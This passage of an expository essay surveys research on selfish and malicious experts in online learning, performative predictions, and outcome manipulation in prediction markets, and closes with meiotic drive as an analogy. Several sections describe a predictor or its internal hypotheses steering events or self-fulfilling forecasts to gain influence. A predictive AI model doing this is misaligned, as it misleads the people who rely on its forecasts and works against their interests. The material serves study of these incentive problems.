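Computer scientists study a more general version of the mixture called prediction with expert advice. In each round, the experts report forecasts, the learner combines them, and each expert and the learner receive a loss between 0 and 1 once the outcome is known. The classical method, multiplicative weights, multiplies each expert's weight by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss and $\eta$ is a learning rate. A similar method, Hedge, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. With log loss and $\eta=1$, Hedge is Bayes' rule.

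Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, gave the experts in this model private beliefs and a motive to misreport them. Their main example was the website FiveThirtyEight, which rates pollsters and gives better-rated ones more influence on its election forecasts. A pollster with a poor rating can lose business. In the model, each expert reports whatever maximises its expected next weight. The update is incentive-compatible exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest for an honest forecast. Quadratic loss, $(p-r)^2$ for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $r$ of 0 or 1, gives such a factor, so multiplicative weights with this loss is already incentive-compatible. Groups of experts also can't raise their total expected weight by colluding.

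Absolute loss, $|p-r|$, where $p$ is the report and $r$ is the outcome, encourages experts to misreport. FiveThirtyEight relied mainly on it for its ratings at the time. An expert with belief $b$ expects a loss of $b(1-p)+(1-b)p$. This is linear in $p$, so the best report is 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. Two experts with beliefs of 0.49 and 1 would therefore report 0 and 1, which average 0.5, although their beliefs average about 0.75.

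This rounding can make the learner lose four times as much as the best expert's beliefs would have. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's worst case, one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's yes-or-no prediction, so the learner loses 1 point every round. Each expert is wrong half the time, but was privately almost undecided whenever it was wrong, so its beliefs lose only about a quarter of a point per round on average.

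With honest experts, a learner that has to answer yes or no can keep its loss close to twice that of the best expert. For selfish experts, Roughgarden and Schrijvers based the weight update on the spherical rule, a proper scoring rule, and proved a factor of $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.41. They proved a lower factor, 2.62, for a learner that may answer with probabilities and uses the Brier score, the scoring-rule form of quadratic loss.

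They also proved that, under absolute loss, no weight-based algorithm that meets some mild technical conditions can make average regret shrink to zero when experts are selfish, whether or not the algorithm is incentive-compatible. A randomising learner can achieve this when experts are honest.

The proof for incentive-compatible algorithms uses a mismatch between absolute loss and the strictly proper score that sets the experts' weights. In the proof, one expert always reports 50%, another always reports 0 and a third always reports 1. The last two are each right half the time, so all three have the same absolute loss. But a strictly proper score has to favour the undecided expert, or else someone who believed 50% would have no reason to say so. The undecided expert therefore gains more weight than its absolute loss justifies. It then starts making confident, wrong predictions, and the learner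 follows it. Under the spherical rule, this makes a yes-or-no learner lose at least 2.2 times as much as the best expert.

Such sequences of events may be rare in practice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts who drifted between being well informed and badly informed. After 200,000 rounds, the incentive-compatible methods had lost about 0.3% more than the best expert, while the standard method, given rounded reports, had lost 14% more.

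### When only relative weight matters

Each expert in that model cares about the weight it has before the learner rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, objected that doubling every expert's weight doesn't give any of them more influence. An expert should instead care about its share of the total weight, and an expert that does may misreport its beliefs even under quadratic loss.

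In their example, one expert believes 50% and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The expert therefore does better to report more than 50%, which lets it keep more weight in that case. When it has many rivals, its best report is $1/(2-\eta)$, which is 67% for a learning rate of 0.5 and 53% for a learning rate of 0.1.

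Freeman and colleagues removed the incentive by borrowing from betting schemes in which each player's payment depends linearly on the player's own loss. Their rule, Weighted-Score Update or WSU, changes expert $i$'s share $\pi_i$ to

$$\pi_i'=\pi_i(1-\eta L_i),\qquad L_i=\ell_i-\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j,$$

so $L_i$ is the expert's loss relative to the weighted average loss. The new shares add up to 1 without any rescaling. The average includes the expert's own loss, but only with weight $\pi_i$, so a higher loss always lowers its share in proportion. An expert that wants the highest expected share has to minimise its expected loss, which a proper loss achieves only through honesty.

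In the rain example with quadratic loss and $\eta=1/2$, WSU gives the expert with a 1% share an expected next share of 1.005% if it honestly reports 60% and 0.83% if it reports 0%. Lying now lowers the expert's expected share, but honesty raises it much less than under Bayes' rule.

With $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, WSU's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ when $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$. This bound grows at the best possible rate for general losses, but it is weaker than a Bayesian mixture's constant bound under log loss. WSU can't use log loss directly because it needs bounded losses. Hedge can achieve regret of order $\ln K$ for quadratic loss, and Freeman and colleagues left open whether an incentive-compatible rule could match that.

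The researchers tested WSU on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. Each season had 267 games and roughly 15,000 participants, of whom 302 in one season and 375 in the next forecast every game. On random groups of these forecasters, WSU did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, and Hedge did better than both. WSU also did much better than its theorem guarantees. For ten experts over 267 games, the theorem allows an excess loss of about 50, while someone who answered 50% every time would lose only 67 in total. The test shows that WSU predicts well, but it provides no evidence about whether WSU makes people more honest, because every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts.

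### Learning slowly as a protection

A designer may not need experts to be exactly honest. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proved that standard online learning algorithms are approximately truthful, so selfish experts report forecasts close to their beliefs. These algorithms need on the order of $\ln(n)/\epsilon^2$ events to find a forecaster within $\epsilon$ of the best among $n$, the same as with honest forecasters.

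The learning rate explains much of this. Suppose the learner softens Bayes' rule by multiplying each weight by $p(x)^\eta$ instead of $p(x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the rain example, an expert with very little weight then maximises its expected next weight by reporting 0% if $\eta=1$, 49% if $\eta=1/2$, and 58.8% if $\eta=0.1$. When $\eta$ is small, weight grows almost in proportion to the log score, and an expert maximises its expected log score by reporting its true belief.

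This slows the learner down. At $\eta=0.1$, the honest expert needs about 2,000 rounds rather than 200 to reach even odds. The guarantee also weakens, because the learner's total log loss can exceed an expert's by up to $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that expert's prior weight. For an expert who starts with 1%, the limit rises from 4.6 nats to 46. The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so over a long enough series, lowering $\eta$ may produce nearly honest reports with less added loss than switching to an exactly truthful rule.

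### Experts who look further ahead

WSU is designed for experts who care only about the next round. Freeman and colleagues showed that an expert who looks two rounds ahead can gain by lying. In their example, two experts have equal weights, and the first expects to outpredict the second by a wide margin in round two. Its gain in that round is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is its weight, so it gains most if the weights are still equal. The first expert therefore shades its round-one report from 70% towards 50% to make its weight vary less. At $\eta=1/2$, the best report is about 69.4%, which raises the expert's expected final weight by only four millionths.

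To remove even this, Freeman and colleagues adapted a method for choosing the winner of a forecasting contest. Their version, ELF-X, holds a lottery for each past event. Expert $i$ wins the point for that event with probability

$$\frac1K\Bigl(1-\ell_i+\frac1K\sum_j\ell_j\Bigr),$$

and the learner follows the expert with the most points. An honest report maximises an expert's chance of winning each point and minimises every rival's chance. The lotteries are independent of one another, so no forecast can affect the points for another event.

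Lotteries add a lot of noise. With ten experts, an expert whose average loss is 0.20, when the average across all ten is 0.25, wins each point with probability 10.5% instead of 10%. Over 267 games it can expect 28.0 points rather than 26.7, but luck typically moves the total by about 5. As one would expect with this much noise, ELF-X predicted the football games less well than WSU, especially with many experts. Freeman and colleagues couldn't prove that ELF-X's average regret shrinks to zero, and they recommended WSU in practice even for forward-looking experts.

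Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, gave the first proof of this kind for a similar method. For each past event, the learner holds a lottery that picks one of the $N$ experts at random and gives it a penalty point with probability $\frac12+\frac14\ell$. The learner follows the expert with the fewest points, and holds all the lotteries again in the next round. The proof depends on using penalties rather than prizes. If the learner kept its old draws, the leading expert could lose its place only in a round when the lottery picked it, which has probability $1/N$. If the lottery gave prizes, the leader could lose its place when any other expert won.

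The regret of this method is at most of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$. The best rate with honest experts is $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so with 100 experts this method's bound is nearly five times as large, even ignoring the $\log T$ factor. The method is less accurate because it uses only one expert's result per event. Giving every expert an independent draw would use more of the data, but Komiyama and colleagues proved that experts can then sometimes gain by lying. They conjecture that every exactly truthful method for such experts has regret of at least order $\sqrt{TN}$.

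Their theorem also needs each expert to believe that events and rivals' forecasts are independent across rounds. Without this, an expert might think that its only rival will be unbeatable unless the rival does badly in round one. The expert's first report then matters only if the rival does badly. If the rival has forecast 90%, it does badly when the event doesn't happen, so the expert should report close to 0% whatever it believes.

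This assumption excludes most interesting hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture, since a hypothesis that learns from the past treats events as connected. A forecaster that maximises its expected log-odds doesn't need the assumption. Reporting honestly maximises each round's expected contribution to its log-odds, however the rounds are related, provided that the forecaster's reports don't influence events or its rivals' reports.

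### Learners who hear one expert at a time

Some learners can consult only one expert per round. For example, an agency might pay one forecaster $1,000 to research a question and never find out what the others would have said. This is called the bandit setting, after the slot machines that a gambler can try only one at a time. Freeman and colleagues extended WSU to it by mixing in some random choices and scaling up the observed loss of rarely chosen experts. They proved that regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, whereas ordinary bandit algorithms achieve $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

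Ensuring honesty seemed to worsen performance here, and in April 2024 Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta proved in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that this algorithm can't do better. They used two experts, one of whom predicts badly for the first 1% of the rounds and perfectly afterwards. The early failures reduce that expert's weight to almost nothing, which makes the algorithm's estimates of that expert's loss extremely erratic.

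The result did not cover other truthful algorithms. A month later, *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) presented incentive-compatible methods with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, the best possible rate even with honest experts. It also showed that subtracting a small correction from the estimated losses brings the original algorithm's regret close to that rate. So in the bandit setting, truthfulness need not slow learning when experts care only about the next round. For forward-looking experts, the only guarantee is Komiyama and colleagues' regret bound of order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$. They think the $T^{2/3}$ dependence can't be improved.

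### Experts who want the learner to fail

An expert might want to increase the learner's mistakes rather than its own weight. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, considered a learner with two experts. The honest expert is right with probability $\mu$. The malicious expert knows every outcome in advance and chooses whether to reveal it or lie, to maximize the learner's absolute loss. The learner uses Hedge's form of the update with a fixed learning rate.

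If the malicious expert must decide in advance when to lie, the learner's long-run average loss is $1-\mu$, the same as if it had followed the honest expert throughout. The malicious expert can do more harm if it can adapt, by lying when its weight is high and, after a lie lowers its weight, telling the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and its own weight recovers. Suppose the honest expert is right 80% of the time ($\mu = 0.8$), each mistake halves an expert's weight before rescaling, and both experts start with equal weight. The malicious expert's weight then moves between one half and one third, and the learner's average loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.227. Bayraktar and colleagues proved that no strategy can raise this loss above $1-\mu^2$, which is 0.36 in this example.

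A learning rate that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ brings the average loss back to $1-\mu$. As the steps get smaller, the malicious expert has less weight to regain by telling the truth and less to lose with each lie.

A Bayesian mixture scored by log loss is harder to harm. If the honest expert starts with half the weight, then by the usual loss bound the mixture's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, whatever the malicious expert knows or does.

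### Honest forecasts of manufactured events

All these theorems assume that the experts cannot affect the events. Roughgarden and Schrijvers let an adversary fix the outcomes in advance, and Komiyama and colleagues let the adversary fix the beliefs too. Proper scoring rules rest on a similar assumption, because they compare different reports while holding the event's probability constant.

A saboteur that brings about events through a side channel can gain weight under an incentive-compatible update without lying. Under WSU with quadratic loss and $\eta=1/2$, the earlier saboteur, which raises the chance of a 1% event to 50%, sees its expected share rise from 1% to 1.12% in the first round. It reaches even odds after nearly 50 rounds, compared with about three under Bayes' rule. WSU slows the saboteur by limiting how much any expert can gain from one event, so it also slows an honest expert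 with a real discovery.

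## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

If people act on a predictor's official forecasts, the predictor still has influence even when every side channel is closed. The traffic manipulator changed the evening's traffic with its morning forecast. A forecast can also change the event it describes, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers rush to withdraw their money. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

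### Forecasts that are accurate once people have read them

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe people's reaction with a function $f$. If the forecaster announces a probability $p$, the event then happens with probability $f(p)$. The announcement is a fixed point if $f(p)=p$, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In their bank-run example,

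$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%. If it then announces 47.6%, the chance falls to 44.6%, and further revisions take it down to 10%. Starting from 70%, the same procedure climbs to 90%. All three forecasts are accurate, but the bank is much better off with the lowest.

A continuous $f$ always has at least one fixed point, but $f$ can have none if it jumps. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without this care and 20% of the time with it. Any forecast up to 70% therefore produces a death rate of 90%, and any higher forecast produces a death rate of 20%.

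A learner that announces the latest death rate would alternate between 90% and 20%. One that announces the average rate so far would eventually stay close to 70%, with about two patients in seven getting the extra care. Its forecasts would match the overall death rate, although no individual patient has a 70% chance of dying.

Demski thought that most learning algorithms do not choose a fixed point in any real sense. They may go in circles or wander forever. One exception is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which uses a lot of computation to search exhaustively for a fixed point. He compared the different possibilities to fashion, where common knowledge kept neckties in business dress for a long time, but popularity can also make a style less attractive.

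A predictor might also reach fixed points without being designed to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical predictor that has learned about a machine whose forecasts always come true, without recognising that it is that machine. If it infers that announcing X would prevent X, it revises the forecast to keep its model of the world consistent, and it may keep revising until it finds a forecast that would come true.

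### What an ordinary score rewards

A forecaster that takes its own influence into account can often get a lower average log loss than it would by announcing a fixed point. This loss is the randomness of the event plus the error in the forecast. At a fixed point the error is zero, but a slightly wrong forecast may reduce the randomness by more than the error it adds. The table shows this for the bank.

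| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

The best-scoring announcement is about 97%, which exaggerates the danger and makes a run almost certain. Even among honest forecasts, the log score gives the newspaper no reason to choose 10% over 90%.

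Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases, even when there is only one fixed point and people's reactions dampen the forecaster's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how $f$ varies, the best announcement is almost never a fixed point. The reason is easiest to see with the log score and two outcomes. Near a fixed point, a tiny change in the announcement costs almost nothing in accuracy, but it changes how predictable the event is. The forecaster's score rises at the rate

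$$f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the probability is exactly one half.

The error depends on how strongly people react. Let $L$ be the most that the event's probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. With quadratic loss and two outcomes, the best announcement satisfies

$$|p-f(p)|\le L\,\bigl|p-\tfrac12\bigr|.$$

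If $L$ is below 1, the announcement is also within $\frac{L}{1-L}|p-\frac12|$ of the only fixed point. Suppose the fixed point is 70% and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the event's chance by 0.2 points. The best announcement is then 76.7% and the actual chance is 71.3%, so the error is as large as the bound allows. If each point raises the chance by 0.4 points, the best announcement is 100%, but the actual chance is only 82%.

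Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. On average, the best announcement was 0.10 from the truth in Euclidean distance, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Their general bound was much looser with five outcomes than with two.

If there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error of the best announcement as small as the designer likes, for any limit $L$ on the forecaster's influence. But the stakes become very uneven. With $L$ at one half and a permitted error of 0.7 percentage points, one such rule makes the penalty for a small misreport about 360 times as large near 67% as near 50%. Every rule with this kind of guarantee provably has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three outcomes, no rule can offer the guarantee, and the unavoidable error is at least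 proportional to $L$ when $L$ is small.

These two-outcome rules also give the forecaster a reason to prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point. A designer who knows that bank runs are bad could choose a rule that favours the fixed point at 10%. The forecaster would then be nearly honest but would still steer the outcome.

In the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum version of this work, one of the researchers explained why no scoring rule can solve the general problem. Only a strictly proper rule makes forecasters without influence honest, and strictly proper rules fail for forecasters with influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring only an estimate of the forecast's error. If the same forecast $p$ applies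 to two independent cases with outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, each 0 or 1, the average of $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$ is exactly $(p-f(p))^2$. A forecaster that minimises this average gains nothing by making events more predictable. The method needs more than one outcome for each forecast, so it can't be used for a newspaper's forecast about a single bank.

Another solution is to adjust the forecast as if the event's probability were fixed, then observe the new probability and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, and that the initial forecast determines which fixed point it reaches. They also find that prices in a prediction market end up close to fixed points if every trader has only a small share of the market. The same is probably true of a Bayesian mixture, as long as no hypothesis has enough weight to move the published forecast much by itself.

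### Rewarding the correction but not the cause

Demski saw another possible problem with learners that ignore their influence on events. Suppose a learner's accuracy is $A(x,y)$, where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ is the event. The learner rewards its components for improving $A$ through $x$ but ignores their effects on $y$. A component could then gain by changing $y$ so that the current $x$ is badly wrong, and then being rewarded for correcting $x$.

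One reader illustrated this with an accuracy function, $A=1-2^{-xy}$. At $x=10$ and $y=1$, accuracy is just below its maximum of 1. Changing $y$ to −1 lowers accuracy to −1,023, and then changing $x$ to −10 restores its original value. A learner that rewards only the second step credits the component with an improvement of about 1,024, and the component can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Such a system would maximise accuracy through one channel while minimising it through another, so no single objective describes what it does. Demski suggested thinking of it as learning to play a game against itself. But he also objected that if a predictor can affect the world only through its forecasts, $x$ and $y$ both depend on the same output, so a component cannot change one without changing the other. He had little confidence in the argument.

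The reader who gave this example had earlier suggested a form of manipulation that avoids the difficulty. A hypothesis could pick a fixed point that its rivals do not expect. Its forecast would then be accurate, so it would not sacrifice any weight, and its rivals would do badly. Demski agreed that this was compatible with myopia, but he thought the real situation was more complicated.

How well this works depends on how much weight the hypothesis already has. Suppose one hypothesis always forecasts a 90% chance of a bank run, and its rivals always forecast 10%. Depositors react to the published forecast, so the real chance is 90% if that forecast is above 30%, and 10% otherwise. If the pessimistic hypothesis has 30% of the weight, the mixture publishes 34% and a run becomes likely. The hypothesis then gains 1.76 nats on its rivals on average, which raises its weight to about 71% in one round.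 If it starts with 20% of the weight, the mixture publishes 26%, the bank is probably safe, and the hypothesis loses 1.76 nats on average. The threshold is a weight of 25%, so the prior determines which forecast is accurate, even though none of the hypotheses plans ahead.

With the more gradual reaction in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a hypothesis whose rivals forecast 10% would need about 97% of the weight before it could make a forecast above 60% come true. By then it would have little weight left to gain. Surprising fixed points therefore help a hypothesis gain power mainly where a small change in the published forecast can cause a large reaction.

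### Betting on events that someone can cause

Bettors can profit by acting directly on the event they bet on, without moving the market's forecast. In 1995 Jim Bell proposed "assassination politics". As Westenberg recounts in *prediction markets are a sure sign that our civilisation is in decay*, anonymous donors would pool money for whoever correctly predicted the date of a public official's death. The killer would be best able to predict the date, and the payment would look like a prize for a good forecast.

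Demski's entropy-market problem generalises this to any unlikely event. His remedy was a refundable deposit, but he noticed that lenders could undo it. The buyer of a 10-cent contract is certain to get back the 80-cent deposit, so a lender could safely lend it for a small fee. The buyer would then risk little more than the 10 cents. He proposed using these deposits to cover loans to bettors on the other side. The deposits would then no longer be safe, which would make lenders more cautious.

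A suspected case of this kind of manipulation came to light in France in April 2026. Polymarket used a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. The sensor recorded spikes on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, and DL News reported that a handful of new accounts won large bets on those days. According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026), the market had given one of the temperatures less than a 1% chance, and an unknown user won about $34,000. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the national weather agency examined the instrument and its data and filed a complaint about tampering. If someone did heat the sensor, they could have won bets by changing the recorded temperature without changing the weather.

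In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, openly decided the outcome of some bets on which words speakers would use during the company's earnings call. People had wagered $84,000. Armstrong ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). DL News reported that he told listeners he had been distracted by following the market. The market itself seems to have been enough to prompt him to say the words, whether or not he had a bet of his own.

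Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, built a model that allows for people like Armstrong. Two players can trade in a market and then cast votes that determine what the bets pay. Some voters may never trade, so a trader who wants to manipulate the result cannot be sure what the others have at stake.

The five-minute Bitcoin bets provide evidence on a much larger scale. Dai and colleagues reject the innocent explanation that the late trading was bookmakers protecting themselves against losses, because many of the suspicious trades came when one side was already almost certain to win, which left little to protect against. Polymarket's fifteen-minute bets settled by the same rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% for them, compared with 50% for the five-minute bets, and the price did not bounce back afterwards.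 A longer bet gives the price more time to move away from the level that decides it, so a last-second push is less likely to change the result.

In the main sample, ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million in the periods that the researchers classed as manipulated, while professional market makers lost $0.6 million. A rigged event therefore does not necessarily hurt the most skilled forecasters most.

### Payments that do not reward harm

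Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the interests of the principal, the person paying for the forecasts. A scheme that isn't principal-aligned might pay a forecaster $1-(p-r)^2$ for announcing a probability $p$ of a terrorist attack, where $r$ is 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it doesn't. After announcing 80%, the forecaster gets 0.96 if there is an attack and 0.36 if there is not, and so has a reason to want one.

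Adding a bonus of 1 whenever there is no attack raises the second payment to 1.36. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so honest forecasting is still the best strategy. It is also large enough that no forecaster, even one who announced 100%, would earn more from an attack than from its absence.

The example also suggests why these schemes cost more as the number of forecasters grows. A market can pay each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast, which limits the total cost however many take part. But if any of them could carry out the attack, each needs a separate bonus. The scheme also requires the principal to say in advance which outcomes are harmful. Shi and colleagues extended their results to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain, and found a similar increase in cost.

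### Forecasts that steer a decision

Forecasters can also influence events by persuading someone else to act. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) distinguishes this from the problem Shi and colleagues studied, in which forecasters cause events themselves.

When a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it leads to, forecasters can give a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them, then no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few cases with it is correct. They proved that, if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast of this kind is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast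 affects the outcome entirely through the decision.

This creates an incentive to steer people towards the most predictable decision, which is the incentive Hudson set out to remove. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 25%. An honest expert leads the decision maker to choose A and gets an average log score of −0.69. An expert who falsely says that A succeeds 20% of the time leads them to choose B, which is easier to predict, and gets a higher score of −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single expert if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

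Markets that guide government decisions can be manipulated more cheaply, because they normally cancel bets about policies that the government does not adopt. One reader of *futarchy fix* pointed out that a rich bettor could bet heavily that a good policy would fail. The government would then reject the policy, and the bettor would get the money back and could repeat the trick. Another reader suggested choosing policies at random, with better-funded policies more likely to be chosen, so that people who backed a policy would sometimes have to face its results.

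Hudson's relative scoring of experts removes the incentive to steer decisions when combined with a suitable decision rule. The decision maker chooses the option that received the most favourable forecast from any expert. If one expert says that A succeeds only 20% of the time and the other honestly says 50%, the decision maker still picks A, and the liar loses 0.22 nats to the honest expert on average. Hudson also proved that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can remove the incentive.

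But Demski's saboteur also gains weight through relative performance. The table applies Hudson's scoring method to the same two options. What one expert knows or can do varies across the table, while the other expert always reports honestly.

| Situation | What the first expert does | Average gain over the other expert (nats) | Decision maker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts know the true chances | Says A succeeds 20% of the time | −0.22 | 50% |
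| Only the first expert knows that B really succeeds 45% of the time | Says B succeeds 51% of the time | +0.09 | 45% |
| The first expert can secretly lower A's chance to 5% | Does so, and forecasts 5% for A | +0.49 | 5% |

In the second case, the first expert has no side channel. It exaggerates B's chances just enough to get the decision maker to choose B, because the other expert's forecast is worst for B. The decision maker loses little, but the first expert again has an incentive to steer the decision. In the third case, the other expert still forecasts 50% for A, so the decision maker chooses A and the saboteur benefits.

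The sabotage would stop working if the other expert knew about it, because both would then forecast 5% for A and neither would gain on the other, whichever option the decision maker chose. Shared knowledge is therefore the most important assumption. It removes the benefit of sabotage even for an expert who can cause events, whereas if only the side channels were closed, an expert with private knowledge could still steer the decision.

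Hudson's experts forecast the result of each option, so they can influence the result only through the decision maker's choice. Demski's hypotheses give a single forecast of what will happen, and can use their messages to change what happens. But both methods score only relative accuracy, so neither penalises a forecaster for making the world worse.

Hudson's assumption that all the experts know the truth cannot hold for a Bayesian mixture that is still learning, because Bayes' rule shifts weight only between hypotheses that make different predictions. The assumption may be reasonable for several copies of one very capable predictor.

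## Genes that spread while harming their species

Natural selection, like Bayes' rule, favors relative success. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies than its alternatives, even if the species does worse. Demski took the phrase "evolving to extinction" from a 2007 essay of that name, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a gene could spread this way until the species dies out.

One of Yudkowsky's hypothetical examples is a gene for copying DNA perfectly. Most mutations are harmful, so carriers have healthier offspring. Carriers can still acquire the rare helpful mutations by breeding with animals that lack the gene. The gene therefore spreads to the whole species, which then cannot adapt when an ice age comes.

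Demski's example is a "toxic gas gene", which poisons the air for every animal but harms carriers slightly less. Suppose that when a fraction $x$ of the animals carry the gene, the gas lowers the survival of non-carriers by $0.2x$ and of carriers by $0.1x$. In a herd of ten with its own air, a single carrier has an advantage of about 1% per generation. If one animal in a million carries the gene and they all share the same air, the advantage is one in ten million, and the gene needs roughly ten million generations to become common. The saboteur starts slowly in the same way when its readers pay attention to it in proportion to its weight.

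### Sperm that disable other sperm

Some real genes spread much faster because they do their harm inside a single animal. Animals have most chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair, so a gene on only one of the two normally ends up in half the sperm. In segregation distortion, also called meiotic drive, a gene gets into more than half of the working sperm by disabling sperm that lack it.

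The best-known example is the *t* haplotype, a long block of linked genes in house mice. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* describes the mechanism as a poison and an antidote. A male with one copy of *t* makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but the poison stops those without it from swimming properly. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that 90–100% of a carrier male's offspring inherit *t*.

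Yudkowsky's essay describes a distorter on the male sex chromosome of some mice that causes all-male litters. This description does not fit *t*, which is on chromosome 17 and passes to both sons and daughters. Some rodents do have driving Y chromosomes, but Presgraves and colleagues report that in at least five lineages a feminising X chromosome counteracts them by making XY animals develop as females.

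*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues, 2013) measured both how often carriers pass on *t* and how much it reduces litter size. When carrier males mated with normal females, 89.7% of 175 pups inherited *t*. Carrier females passed it to 51.8% of 203 pups, close to the usual half. When both parents were carriers, litters were about 40% smaller, with four pups instead of seven, because embryos with two copies died. A loss of roughly this size is expected, since half the eggs and 90% of the fertilizing sperm carry *t*, so 45% of embryos get two copies.

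While *t* is rare, carriers seldom mate with each other and the cost is small. If a carrier male passes *t* to a fraction $d$ of his offspring, mating is random and there are no other costs, the share of carriers among adults settles at

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1-d}{d}},$$

which is two thirds when $d$ is 0.9. In the Swiss barn that Lindholm and colleagues studied, four of the twelve founding mice carried *t* in 2002, and 61% of the potential parents did in 2005. But Presgraves and colleagues give a range of 0 to about 30% for natural populations, so *t* probably has other costs.

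### Extinction in a model and in cages

Yudkowsky's all-male litters match a model in Hamilton's *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967). A father passes his Y chromosome only to sons. Suppose sperm carrying a mutant Y always outcompete sperm carrying an X, so that males with the mutant have only sons. Mating is random, each female has two offspring, and one male in a thousand carries the mutant at the start. A carrier has two sons with each mate and a normal male has one, so the odds that a male carries the mutant double every generation. If $F$ is the number of females and $p$ is the share of males with the mutant, the next generation has $F(1-p)$ females.

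| Generation | Males with the mutant | Females left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 970 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 |
| 12 | 80% | 67 |
| 14 | 94% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.08 |

By the 12th generation there are about five males for every female. A carrier then has 0.39 sons on average and a normal male 0.20, compared with two and one at the start. Carriers still have about twice as many sons as normal males, but neither kind has enough to replace itself. The expected number of females falls below one in the 15th generation, as Hamilton found.

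Hamilton found that a driving X chromosome spreads about a third as fast as a driving Y, because an X spends only a third of its generations in males. The population grows at first because it has more females.

Lyttle tested a close imitation of a driving Y in fruit flies. He joined a chromosome carrying a natural distorter to the Y chromosome, so that the two entered the same sperm and carrier males fathered only sons. In his first experiments, these males competed with normal flies in cages. The altered males were generally two to four times as fit as normal males, whatever their starting share of the population. The caged populations usually died out within about seven generations because there were too few females. The altered males were less successful against flies from wild stocks that already had genes suppressing the distorter.

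Lyttle (1979) then tracked how such genes accumulated in four sets of cages. In the third part of *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems*, Lyttle (1981) reported that populations usually built up suppressors gradually, which moved the sex ratio back towards 1:1.

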